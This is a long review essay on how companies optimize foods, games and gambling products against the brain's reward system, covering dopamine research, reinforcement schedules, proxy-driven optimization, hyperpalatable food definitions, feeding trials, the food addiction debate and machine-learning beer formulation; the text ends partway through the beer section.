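# AI-driven optimization of foods, games and gambling products against the human reward system, and how regulators could respond

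## How product optimization acts on the reward system

Product optimization means repeatedly changing a product to raise a measured score, such as how much people like it, how long they use it or how much they spend on it. Food companies did this with tasting panels, and slot machine makers with payout schedules, long before either had machine learning. The score usually depends on the reward system, the brain circuits that make some experiences wanted, liked and repeated. Many of these circuits use the chemical messenger dopamine. A company can act on them without knowing anything about them. If it keeps the versions that people come back to and drops the others, its product will drift towards whatever the circuits respond to.

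The best-studied of these circuits runs from the ventral tegmental area, a cluster of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the forebrain. The review *Neural mechanisms of food preference and reward processing* (2026) describes regions around this circuit, in the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, some of which assign values to options while others hold back impulses. The system affects behaviour through what psychologists call reinforcement, in which a rewarding outcome makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur.

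### Wanting, liking and learning

People mostly want what they like, but experiments have separated wanting from liking. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge thought so too until his experiments on rats changed his mind, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the experiments. Researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the rats' nucleus accumbens and a neighbouring region. The rats stopped eating, drinking and pursuing other rewards, but they still seemed to like sweetness. When a sweet solution was put into their mouths, they licked their lips as before, as human infants do when they taste sugar. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no sign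 of liking it more.

People show the same split between wanting and liking. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains are short of dopamine, give normal pleasure ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. When doctors treat them with drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, which sometimes grow into compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. This split is crucial to interpreting a company's usage figures, because purchases, clicks and hours of play measure wanting, and all of them can rise without people enjoying the product more.

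In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people over-respond to anything associated with the drug, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or falls. They now extend the theory to some gamblers and binge eaters, citing brain scans that show heightened responses to gambling and food cues. They are defending their own theory, and rival accounts put more weight on withdrawal or habit. The evidence that wanting and liking are separate is stronger than the evidence that the distinction applies to any particular product.

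Dopamine also has a role in learning. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the standard account to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague on recordings from monkeys. Most of the dopamine neurons fired faster when an unexpected reward arrived, did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and slowed when an expected reward failed to come. That is the pattern of a reward prediction error, the gap between the value an animal expected and the value it got. In the usual notation,

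$$\delta = r + \gamma V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $V$ is the total future reward that the animal predicts from a given situation, and $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that shrinks rewards still to come. After each experience the animal shifts its prediction $V_{\text{now}}$ by a fraction of $\delta$.

Suppose a chime always precedes a prize. At first the prize is a surprise and produces a prediction error. After many pairings the prize is expected and produces no error, but the chime still comes without warning and produces one instead. The dopamine response has moved from the reward to the cue, which helps explain how a notification sound or a wrapper alone can make someone pursue the reward. There is also causal evidence for dopamine's role in learning. When experimenters stimulated rats' dopamine neurons with light, the rats learned about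 a cue that they would otherwise have ignored as redundant.

Some findings do not fit the reward prediction error theory of dopamine. Dopamine release climbs as animals approach a reward they fully expect, which the theory's basic equation does not predict, and dopamine supports some learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either improve the theory a great deal or drop it. Studies across species and methods have replicated the basic observation that better-than-expected outcomes drive dopamine release and learning.

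### Why unpredictable rewards sustain behaviour

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that links actions to rewards. Doyle, Freeman and Huskinson (2025), in *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, define the main ones. On a fixed ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, such as every 20th lever press. On a variable ratio schedule, that number varies around an average. On a random ratio schedule, every action has the same chance of a reward, so "random ratio 20" means a 5% chance per press. Gambling uses a random ratio schedule, according to *Understanding the psychology of mobile gambling* (2016). *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* (2025) finds similar schedules in video games, where a rare item may drop after an unpredictable number of kills, and in loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents.

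Prediction errors partly explain why these schedules have such a hold. If a cue always leads to a reward worth 1, the error at delivery shrinks to zero as the animal learns. If the cue leads to the reward only half the time, the prediction settles at 0.5, and from then on every win produces an error of +0.5 and every loss an error of −0.5. But the uncertain cue's predicted value is only half that of the certain one, and Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats were drawn more strongly to a cue that led to a reward 50% of the time than to one that always did. They conclude that uncertainty itself amplifies wanting.

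Unpredictable schedules also make it hard to notice that rewards have stopped. On a fixed ratio of 20, a single unrewarded 20th press shows that something has changed. On a random ratio of 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 presses in a row will go unrewarded while the machine is still paying normally, and the chance of an unbroken run of misses drops below 5% only after about 60 presses. Behaviour that was rewarded only occasionally therefore tends to continue longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded regularly. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (2016) connects this effect to gamblers who play on through long losing runs, but also notes a view that the evidence on gambling is sparse.

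In the experiments that Doyle and colleagues review, monkeys' preference for unpredictable rewards grew with the effort required. The monkeys chose between two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine, one on a fixed schedule and one on a variable schedule. At an average of 30 presses per dose, two of four monkeys reliably favoured the variable lever. Five of seven did at 100 presses, and all six did at 200. When the researchers put food on the variable schedule and cocaine on the fixed one, monkeys chose food more often at 200 presses but not at 100. Because the samples are tiny and the animals were working for a drug, these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

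Habits in the strict sense are actions that a situation triggers whatever their outcome. In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, van Timmeren and Clark (2026) write that such habits may form more easily when outcomes are predictable, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that unpredictable rewards create them. They suggest that gambling could still become habitual because every bet brings excitement or escape from distress, even though wins are uncertain.

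### The optimization loop

Companies either design such features or find them by search. The search follows much the same cycle whatever the product. A studio tuning a mobile puzzle game is one example.

1. The studio chooses an objective, the quantity that the process will raise. It may care about enjoyment, but it cannot observe enjoyment in millions of players, so it settles on a proxy, a measurable stand-in: the share of new players who return the next day.
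2. It measures responses. Its logs record how hard each level was, when rewards arrived and who came back.
3. It fits a surrogate model to these records. The model takes the settings of a design and predicts the return rate, so most designs never need to reach a player.
4. It generates candidates, from new difficulty curves to new artwork and messages, and ranks them by predicted score.
5. It puts the top few into an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users different versions and compares what they do.
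6. It adds the results to its records, refits the model and starts again.

The surrogate model is useful because live tests need so many players. To detect a rise in next-day return from 40% to 41%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, the studio needs about 38,000 players in each group. Testing 1,000 designs that way would take about 38 million players. The studio still needs live tests, however, because a search through thousands of predictions will turn up some designs that the model overrates.

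Products differ in how often this cycle can repeat. A snack maker can optimize the recipe before sale, but every buyer gets the same version, and any improvement has to wait for a new production run. A game studio can change prices, difficulty and rewards from its servers after purchase and see the effect within days. A betting company can personalize each offer, choosing the bonus, timing and wording from the customer's own record, and the customer's response becomes data for the next offer.

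AI changes the economics of each step. Generative models produce candidates in bulk, and better surrogate models replace a larger share of the tests on people. Individual targeting becomes practical, for instance through uplift models, which predict how much an offer will change a given customer's behaviour. As of 2026, software agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) can write a variant, release it to some users, read the results and build the next one. Whether a particular food, game or betting company lets agents run this whole loop has to be established case by case.

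Advertising is an early example of where this leads. Ramsøy (2026), who works at the neuromarketing company Neurons, observes in *From metric to model* that once companies can generate ad variants in minutes, they face much more pressure to judge them by automated prediction instead of human testing.

### How directly companies can measure reward

Purchases and ratings record what people chose and what they report liking, but not the activity of the reward system. For two decades, researchers have asked whether brain imaging could do better. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity but does not measure dopamine.

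Brain activity in a small group of people can modestly forecast the choices of a larger market. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people while they decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects the wider public funded weeks later. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the volunteers' own choices but not the market's. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025), Genevsky, Tong and Knutson compared laboratory data on crowdfunding and video viewing with the choices of 2,956 and 992 people online, respectively. Accumbens activity forecast the online choices in both cases, but the volunteers' own choices did not in either. They suggest that people largely share the first emotional response to an option, while the deliberation that follows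 is more personal. Data from about 20 to 25 volunteers were enough to make the forecasts. Brain activity had less of an advantage where the online group resembled the volunteers, because in that part of the crowdfunding data the volunteers' choices also forecast the result.

In *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) showed 22 people photographs of 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu and compared their brain responses with a year of sales. The response at one spot in the ventral striatum, the region containing the nucleus accumbens, had a correlation of 0.28 with sales, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation between dishes. The team had located that spot using the same volunteers' preferences. At two spots taken from earlier research, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.15, and neither was statistically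 significant. Adding the brain signal to price, portion weight, survey answers and the volunteers' choices raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 33%, probably too small a gain to justify the cost of renting a scanner.

A model that predicts brain responses without a scanner would change that calculation. In May 2026 researchers at Meta described one, TRIBE v2, trained and tested on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It predicts the fMRI response to video, sound and text. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's predictions match a group's average response better than most individual members' own scans do. But its accuracy is two to three times lower in the regions beneath the cortex, including the nucleus accumbens.

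So far there is little evidence that such predictions can identify what people will come back to. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran the earlier version of the model on 48 YouTube videos and compared the predicted response, second by second, with the moments that viewers replayed most. The correlation was 0.06, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero and no better than using the loudness of the soundtrack. A more elaborate readout reached 0.47, but so did a control that ignored the brain predictions, because both had learned that replays follow a common pattern over the opening minute. The test is inconclusive because this version of the model leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the brain region that the earlier successes relied on.

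Commercial measures can also be inconsistent. Ramsøy cites a comparison in which several neuromarketing vendors scored the same advertisements for "engagement" and their scores barely correlated. But he concedes that recommender systems and click predictors work well without a valid measure of any mental state. This matters more for optimization, because a system that uses spending records to increase spending can act on the reward system without measuring it.

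### When the score and the user's welfare diverge

A proxy is harmless as long as it rises and falls with the thing it stands for. Playing time tracks enjoyment up to a point, beyond which it may track lost sleep. When a company searches for designs that score well on a proxy, the effect on users depends on this relationship and on how many designs the company searches.

Let a company draw $N$ designs at random, score them all and sell the best. Measure both the score and users' welfare (how well off the product leaves them, counting health, money and time as well as pleasure) in standard deviations from the average design, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two across designs. If the relationship is a straight line, a design with score $s$ has expected welfare $\rho s$, so the winner's expected welfare is $\rho$ times the expected value of the highest score. For scores that follow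 a normal distribution, that highest score is known:

| Designs searched | Expected score of the best | Expected welfare if ρ = −0.3 | Expected welfare if ρ = +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | +0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.97 | +0.97 |

The −0.3 is an assumed value, chosen for illustration. At that value, moving from 10 designs to 1,000 roughly doubles the harm, even though nobody at the company intends any and the proxy is only weakly opposed to welfare. At +0.3, the same search doubles the benefit. More optimization therefore helps users when $\rho$ is positive and harms them when it is negative, and the sign depends heavily on the objective. Betting revenue is money that customers have lost, so it is opposed to their financial interest from the start, whereas a taste rating at least records the eater's enjoyment.

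Rough predictions for many designs can replace careful testing of a few. If a surrogate model's predictions correlate with the true score at only 0.5, choosing the design with the highest predicted score among 1,000 gives an expected true score of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62, slightly more than choosing the best of 10 with a flawless test. If the model's errors are unrelated to welfare, the harm at $\rho = -0.3$ is 0.49 standard deviations, also slightly more than with the 10-design test.

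This depends on several assumptions. One is that the designs are independent draws, but a generative model may produce a thousand variations on one idea, which amount to far fewer than a thousand real options. Conversely, a loop that learns from each round does not draw at random and can push the score well beyond the best of the first batch. Another assumption is that the company selects on the score alone, with no check on harm. The most doubtful assumption is that the relationship is linear. If longer play means more enjoyment among ordinary designs but compulsion among extreme ones, play time and enjoyment will be positively correlated in a sample of ordinary designs, and a company that relies on that correlation will not encounter the harmful designs until it searches hard enough to reach them.

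## Hyperpalatable foods before AI

For decades food companies optimized products by hand, with volunteers tasting samples and analysts fitting curves to their scores. The best-known practitioner is Howard Moskowitz, an American psychologist and market researcher who worked on Prego spaghetti sauce and Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of work produced foods that people overeat or foods that can be addictive in the way cigarettes are.

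### The bliss point

Moskowitz began at the US Army's research laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts. The Army's problem was that soldiers in the field grew bored with their rations, threw them away half-eaten and went short of calories (Moss, 2013, *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*). Moskowitz told the documentary producer Retro Report that, in his research on sweetness, he gave people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asked how sweet each one tasted and how much they liked it. Liking rose with sweetness up to a middle level, called the bliss point, and then fell.

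The simplest curve with this shape is

$$L(s) = a + bs - cs^2$$

where $s$ is the amount of sugar, $L$ is the average liking score, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the ratings. It peaks at $s = b/2c$. With invented values of $a = 20$, $b = 10$ and $c = 0.5$, the bliss point is 10% sugar, which scores 70. At 8% sugar the score is still 68, so a company could remove a fifth of the sugar and lose almost no appeal. Moss found a similarly flat top in a report on Dr Pepper, where a whole range of flavouring levels gave close to the maximum liking.

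Real products have many ingredients, and the best amount of one depends on the others. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Like What You Like*, Moskowitz explains that for Vlasic pickles he used a mathematical model to relate the ingredients and their interactions to liking. With two ingredients, such a model might be

$$L = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 - c_1x_1^2 - c_2x_2^2 + dx_1x_2$$

The best amount of the first ingredient is then $(b_1 + dx_2)/2c_1$, which depends on the amount of the second. Someone who tuned the salt and then the vinegar would have to adjust the salt again. The surrogate model, fitted to a few dozen samples, gives the best amounts of both at once and predicts scores for recipes that nobody has cooked. For the new Dr Pepper flavour, Moskowitz started with 59 variations of sweetness, according to Moss's account in NPR's *How The Food Industry Helps Engineer Our Cravings*.

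All this work scored foods by how much people liked them, a proxy for the repeat purchases a food company wants. Liking is also an imperfect guide to how much people eat. A food becomes less pleasant as a person eats it, an effect called sensory-specific satiety, and this happens faster with some foods than with others. The recipe people like most in a tasting may therefore not be the one they eat most of at dinner.

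### A definition in numbers

Researchers long described very palatable foods with loose terms such as "fast food" or "sweets". *Hyper-Palatable Foods* (Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan, 2019) replaced these with nutrient thresholds. The researchers took 75 solid foods that 14 earlier papers had used as examples and calculated the fat, sugar, carbohydrate and sodium in each. Two of them separately plotted the results, looked for clusters and used the lowest values in each cluster as its thresholds. A food is hyperpalatable if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

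| Combination | First condition | Second condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | More than 25% of calories from fat | At least 0.30% sodium by weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | More than 20% of calories from fat | More than 20% of calories from sugar | Cake, ice cream, brownies |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | More than 40% of calories from carbohydrate | At least 0.20% sodium by weight | Crackers, pretzels, popcorn |

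Carbohydrate here excludes sugar and fibre, which leaves mostly starch.

Plain M&M's are about 55% sugar by weight, according to *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026). Fat has 9 kcal per gram, while sugar, other carbohydrates and protein have 4. Even if everything in M&M's except the sugar were fat, sugar would supply 35% of the calories, well over the threshold. Fat supplies more than 20% of the calories if it makes up more than 10% of the weight and the remainder is carbohydrate and protein. Gearhardt and colleagues describe M&M's as high in fat and give a range of 10–35% by weight for foods such as chocolate. At 20%, fat would supply 36% of the calories and sugar 44%. M&M's are therefore hyperpalatable under the fat and sugar rule. Gummy bears and hard candy are not, because they fit none of the three combinations. The definition does not cover drinks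 such as Dr Pepper.

Fazzino and colleagues applied the thresholds to 7,757 foods in a US government database and found that 62% qualified as hyperpalatable. Among foods labelled as reduced in fat or calories, 80% qualified. No raw fruit, fresh meat or fresh fish qualified, but carrots glazed with sugar and cooked in butter did.

Hyperpalatable food overlaps heavily with ultra-processed food but is a different category. The NOVA classification sorts foods by how they are processed, and its ultra-processed group consists of industrial products made mostly from extracted ingredients and additives. *Nutrients or processing?* analyzed 2,665 items from a British diet survey and found that 47% were hyperpalatable, and about four-fifths of those were also ultra-processed. Most hyperpalatable foods also far exceed the thresholds for hyperpalatability. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their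 nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* (Jun, Knowles and Fazzino, 2025) covered 314,229 foods from 17 countries and found that the hyperpalatable ones exceeded the thresholds by 70–229%.

*Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026) argues that the concept is circular because researchers choose nutrient combinations that are common in foods people overeat, then attribute the overeating to a palatability they never measured. This is a fair criticism of the explanation. But the thresholds don't include how much anyone eats, so researchers can test whether meals that meet them lead to higher intake. The paper also asks why home cooking with the same nutrients would not be just as addictive. This is a good question because the definition doesn't distinguish factory recipes from buttered vegetables such as the glazed carrots.

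### Brands that tobacco companies owned

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, cigarette makers owned some of the largest American food companies. Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. In *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system*, Fazzino, Jun and colleagues (2023) used the tobacco companies' internal documents to identify their food brands, then compared 105 foods from those brands with 587 foods from other companies from 1988 to 2001. The tobacco-owned foods were 29% more likely to exceed the hyperpalatability thresholds for fat and sodium, and 80% more likely to exceed those for carbohydrates and sodium. *The battle over "food addiction"* (2025) cites the study as evidence that tobacco companies added sugar, but the differences the study found were in salty foods.

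By 2018, more than 57% of foods met the thresholds for fat and sodium, whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand. Competitors may have copied the tobacco companies, or the whole industry may have been moving in the same direction. Fazzino says in KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food* that the data cannot show what the companies intended. The earlier difference between tobacco-owned brands and others does not prove that the companies changed any recipes, because they may have favoured brands that sold salty products such as crackers and processed meat.

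Internal company documents are better evidence of intent. In *Tobacco Industry Contributions to the Development of Ultraprocessed Food*, Schmidt (2026) used previously undisclosed ones to trace the development of Lunchables, boxes of crackers, cheese and deli meat that Kraft General Foods made under Philip Morris. Lunchables went on sale in 1989 and brought in $200 million in their first year, according to The Examination's *A researcher explains how Big Tobacco engineered Lunchables to target kids* (2026). Schmidt found that Philip Morris had flavour technology for making low-nicotine cigarettes more palatable and applied it to lower-fat cheese and meat, according to Michigan Public's *Big Tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (2026). The Consumer Brands Association, an industry group, responded that food companies follow US Food and Drug Administration safety standards.

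These findings show that methods used for cigarettes were also used for food, but not that the food became addictive. Making low-fat cheese taste better is ordinary food engineering, no matter who invented the technique.

### Feeding trials

The first randomized trial to test whether ultra-processed food makes people eat more was *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. They received about twice the calories they needed and ate as much or as little as they wanted. The researchers closely matched the meals on the two diets for calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, sodium and fibre.

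People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, with a standard error of 106. The difference shrank slightly, to 459 kcal a day, in the second week of each diet. They gained 0.9 kg over the two weeks of ultra-processed food and lost 0.9 kg over the two weeks of unprocessed food. Only 0.4 kg of the gain was body fat, and some of the rest may have been water, since they also ate more salt.

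The participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, though they would be expected to prefer the ultra-processed one if people overate it for its taste. *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* quotes an earlier review's conclusion that palatability influences what people eat but not how much. The ratings measured liking, and wanting can change without liking, so they do not rule out a role for the reward system. But the trial suggests simpler explanations.

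The first is speed. People ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute, perhaps because the food was softer. Earlier research suggests that a 20% change in eating rate changes intake by 10–13%. In Hall's trial, people whose eating rate differed more between the diets also tended to differ more in intake. The correlation was 0.45, which statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that difference.

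Energy density is another possible cause. The ultra-processed meals had little fibre of their own, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks. This matched the two sets of meals overall, but drinks do little to fill people up, and the solid food in the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram. Protein may have mattered too. It supplied a slightly smaller share of calories in the ultra-processed diet, and people ate the same amount of it on both diets, as if they kept eating until they had enough protein. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the extra intake.

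*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* (2020) argues that eating rate and energy density explain how much people eat better than palatability does. If that is right, a company can raise consumption by making food softer or more energy-dense without raising its taste scores, and a regulator who looked only for attempts to make food more pleasurable would miss it.

A British trial tested whether the problem disappears when an ultra-processed diet is nutritionally sound. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025) reports on 55 adults in England who had a body mass index of 25 to 40 (overweight to severely obese) and normally got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They received ultra-processed meals for eight weeks and minimally processed meals for another eight weeks, all in unlimited amounts and in line with the government's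 nutrition advice. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87).

So people can lose weight on ultra-processed food, at least when it replaces a worse diet, but they lost more without it. Neither trial varied softness, density or protein separately, so neither can show how much each contributed. The trials are also short, lasting 2 days to 8 weeks with about 10 to 55 participants each, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* (2026).

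### The comparison with cigarettes

Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt argue that many ultra-processed foods have more in common with cigarettes than with fruit and vegetables. They write that tobacco leaves and maize did little harm for centuries, until manufacturers turned them into products that deliver a reward efficiently. Their article is a conceptual comparison that draws on history and addiction science without a systematic search of the evidence. The Milbank Quarterly's webinar slides, *The Engineering and Regulation of Ultraprocessed Foods* (2026), condense the argument into four levers: dose, speed, sensory design and availability.

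Most cigarettes contain 1–2% nicotine by weight. Less would have too little effect on smokers, and more would make them feel sick. Gearhardt and colleagues think that food companies tune refined carbohydrates and fat in the same way, and they emphasize the combination of the two. Few natural foods are high in both. Drawing largely on animal research, they write that dopamine can rise to 300% above its baseline when fat and carbohydrate are combined, compared with 120–150% for fat alone. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose in one respect. Nicotine has to stay within a narrow range, whereas sugar appeals to people at concentrations from 10% in a soda to 99% in hard candy.

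Drugs that reach the brain faster tend to be more addictive. Cigarette makers grind tobacco into pulp and treat it with ammonia, which may help the lungs absorb nicotine. Food manufacturers remove fibre, protein and water, and some add enzymes that start breaking down the starch before anyone eats it. Hall's finding about eating rate supports part of this comparison, but inhaled nicotine reaches the brain within seconds, while most of the sugar in a biscuit has to pass through the gut first.

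Two flavour designers from Givaudan, one of the world's largest flavour companies, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that they wanted a burst of taste with a finish that did not linger, so that people would eat more. When the interviewer asked whether they were trying to create an addictive taste, one replied that "addictive" was a good word. The interview is direct evidence of what the two designers were aiming for, but not of whether they succeeded.

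The last lever is availability. Preservatives, sealed wrappers, vending machines and microwave ovens let people eat almost anywhere. Gearhardt and colleagues point out that smokers crave cigarettes less in places where they cannot smoke, such as aeroplanes. People can snack in most places, so few places reduce their cravings for snacks in the same way.

Their best case for looking at the whole product is the nicotine patch, which can contain more nicotine than a cigarette but has little potential for addiction because it releases the drug slowly and offers no taste or ritual. If delivery matters that much for nicotine, a food's ingredient list may be a poor guide to its risks. They also accept that ultra-processed foods differ greatly. They put soda, sweets and fast food at the dangerous end and suggest that almond milk and some jarred pasta sauces carry less risk. Moskowitz's most famous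 success was a jarred pasta sauce, so optimizing a food for liking does not automatically put it in the worst group.

### The food addiction dispute

Researchers usually measure food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that Gearhardt and Brownell published with William Corbin in 2009. It applies the diagnostic criteria for drug dependence to eating, with questions about cravings, failed attempts to cut down and eating that continues despite harm. The 2016 version covers 11 symptoms. A person meets the threshold for food addiction by reporting at least two symptoms and significant distress or impairment.

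People who meet the threshold do not have an official diagnosis, because neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, lists food addiction, although both list binge eating disorder. Critics take this as a sign that the evidence is inadequate. *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* (Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt, 2026), a reply to one critique, argues that official categories have been slow to recognize addictions before. For decades experts called cocaine and nicotine "habituating" instead of addictive, because neither fitted a model based on opioids, with escalating tolerance and severe physical withdrawal. When the US Surgeon General declared cigarettes addictive in 1988, he did not require marked tolerance or withdrawal. This history is a good reason not to treat the manuals as definitive,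 but it is not evidence that they should list food addiction.

Critics also object that nobody has identified an addictive substance in food that corresponds to nicotine. Sugar and fat are nutrients, and most people eat them without losing control. Gearhardt and colleagues reply that the product as a whole creates the addiction. Gambling disorder offers some support, since both manuals recognize it and it involves no substance. But the reply makes the theory harder to test. Researchers can change the dose of nicotine and watch what smokers do, but for a similar test with food they would first have to agree on which mixture of fat, starch, texture and flavour to vary.

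In *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Darcey, Guo and colleagues scanned 50 healthy adults before and after a 418 kcal milkshake high in fat and sugar. They used positron emission tomography (PET) with a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. When the brain releases dopamine, it displaces some of the tracer and the signal falls. Stimulant drugs lower the signal by about 10–20%. The average signal was about 2.9 both before and after the milkshake, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). Body fat did not predict the response.

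This is strong evidence against the popular claim that such foods flood the brain with dopamine as stimulants do, but much weaker evidence against addiction. Nicotine lowers the signal by only about 5%, and some studies have failed to detect even that, so finding no change after a food cannot rule out that it is addictive. The second scan also began 30 minutes after the first sip and would have missed a brief response to the taste, although the researchers found no sign of an early peak that had faded during the scan. Smaller studies had reported a response, including *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum* (Carnell, Steele and colleagues, 2023), but Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results from small samples were flukes.

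Responses also varied widely. People whose signal fell after the milkshake rated it more pleasant than the others did (73 against 48) and wanted more of it. But the researchers formed these groups after seeing the scans, and across the whole sample neither rating was significantly related to the dopamine response. They had also excluded anyone with disordered eating, and few of the volunteers reported symptoms of food addiction. Gearhardt and colleagues raise the same problem when critics cite Hall's trial as evidence that people do not go through withdrawal, because the trial was not designed to look for withdrawal and did not select people who were likely to have it. Gearhardt discloses paid and unpaid consulting for non-profits and law firms on ultra-processed food, which is relevant because lawsuits against food companies now rely on the addiction argument.

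The best-supported claim is that these foods lead people to overeat. In controlled conditions, people ate more on an ultra-processed diet, which can be explained without addiction. The evidence on long-term harm is observational. *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction* (2024) cites four studies that followed people for about 7 to 19 years, in which those who ate the most ultra-processed food had a 25–62% higher risk of death than those who ate the least. People who eat a lot of these foods differ from others in many ways, and such studies can only partly adjust for those differences.

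There is also reasonable evidence that some people eat compulsively. Darcey and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of adults in non-clinical samples meet the criteria for food addiction, and those affected describe serious harm. One person with type 2 diabetes, quoted in the Milbank slides, could not stop before finishing a dozen doughnuts. But a questionnaire cannot separate the product's effect from the person's vulnerability. Food addiction also often accompanies binge eating disorder, which may account for many of the same symptoms.

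It has not been proven that hyperpalatable foods are addictive in the clinical sense, and studies so far have mostly tested the wrong people to settle the question. Researchers could test this better by recruiting people with high scores on the Yale Food Addiction Scale, giving them foods that differ in one property at a time, and measuring how hard they work for each food and what happens when they have to stop eating it.

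## Machine learning in food formulation

Moskowitz related liking to a handful of ingredients, using tastings he had to organize and pay for. Machine learning models can work with hundreds of chemical measurements at once and learn from existing online reviews. The clearest public example is a 2024 study of Belgian beer. Newer systems also choose ingredients and propose recipes, and large food companies have adopted some of these tools. There is modest evidence that the tools can make food taste better, but much less that they make people eat more of it.

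### Predicting which beers people like

For *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) bought 250 Belgian beers in 22 styles and measured 226 chemical properties of each. A trained panel of 16 people scored the beers on 50 attributes, drinking from black glasses that hid the colour. The researchers also collected more than 180,000 reviews from the website RateBeer. The brewer AB InBev owned RateBeer and had staff on the research team.

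The panel and the public often disagreed, and their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.29. More expensive beers tended to score higher on RateBeer, where price and score had a correlation of 0.49. The correlation was only 0.19 for the panel, which tasted blind. RateBeer's reviewers are also mostly enthusiasts who prefer speciality beers to lager, so a model that predicts their scores is partly predicting reputation and enthusiasts' tastes.

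The researchers trained ten types of model on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75. Gradient boosting did best on the RateBeer scores. This method starts by predicting the average score for every beer. It then fits a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether lactic acid is above a certain level, to the errors that remain. It adds a fraction of the tree's correction to the prediction and repeats the process many times:

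$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\,h_m(x)$$

Here $x$ is a beer's chemical measurements, $F_m$ is the prediction after $m$ trees, $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\nu$ is a small number that sets the size of each step. If $\nu$ is 0.1 and a tree isolates a group of beers that scores 0.8 above the current prediction, the prediction for those beers rises by 0.08. Small steps make the model less likely to fit patterns found only in the beers it was trained on.

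Gradient boosting explained 67% of the variation in the public's overall appreciation of beers outside its training data, but only 9% of the variation in the panel's. Ordinary linear regression fitted the training beers perfectly but predicted new ones less accurately than guessing the average would have. Lasso, a version of linear regression that ignores the least useful variables, came close to gradient boosting, the best model, explaining 64% of the variation across all the RateBeer scores against 69%. Most of the success seems to have come from the data, and a small part from the more elaborate model.

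### From prediction to a better beer

To find out which compounds drove the predictions, the researchers first added up how much each measurement had helped the trees to reduce their errors. They also used a method called SHAP, which divides each beer's prediction among its measurements:

$$F(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction and $\phi_j$ is the amount by which measurement $j$ moves this beer's prediction up or down. A measurement that moves many predictions a long way is important to the model.

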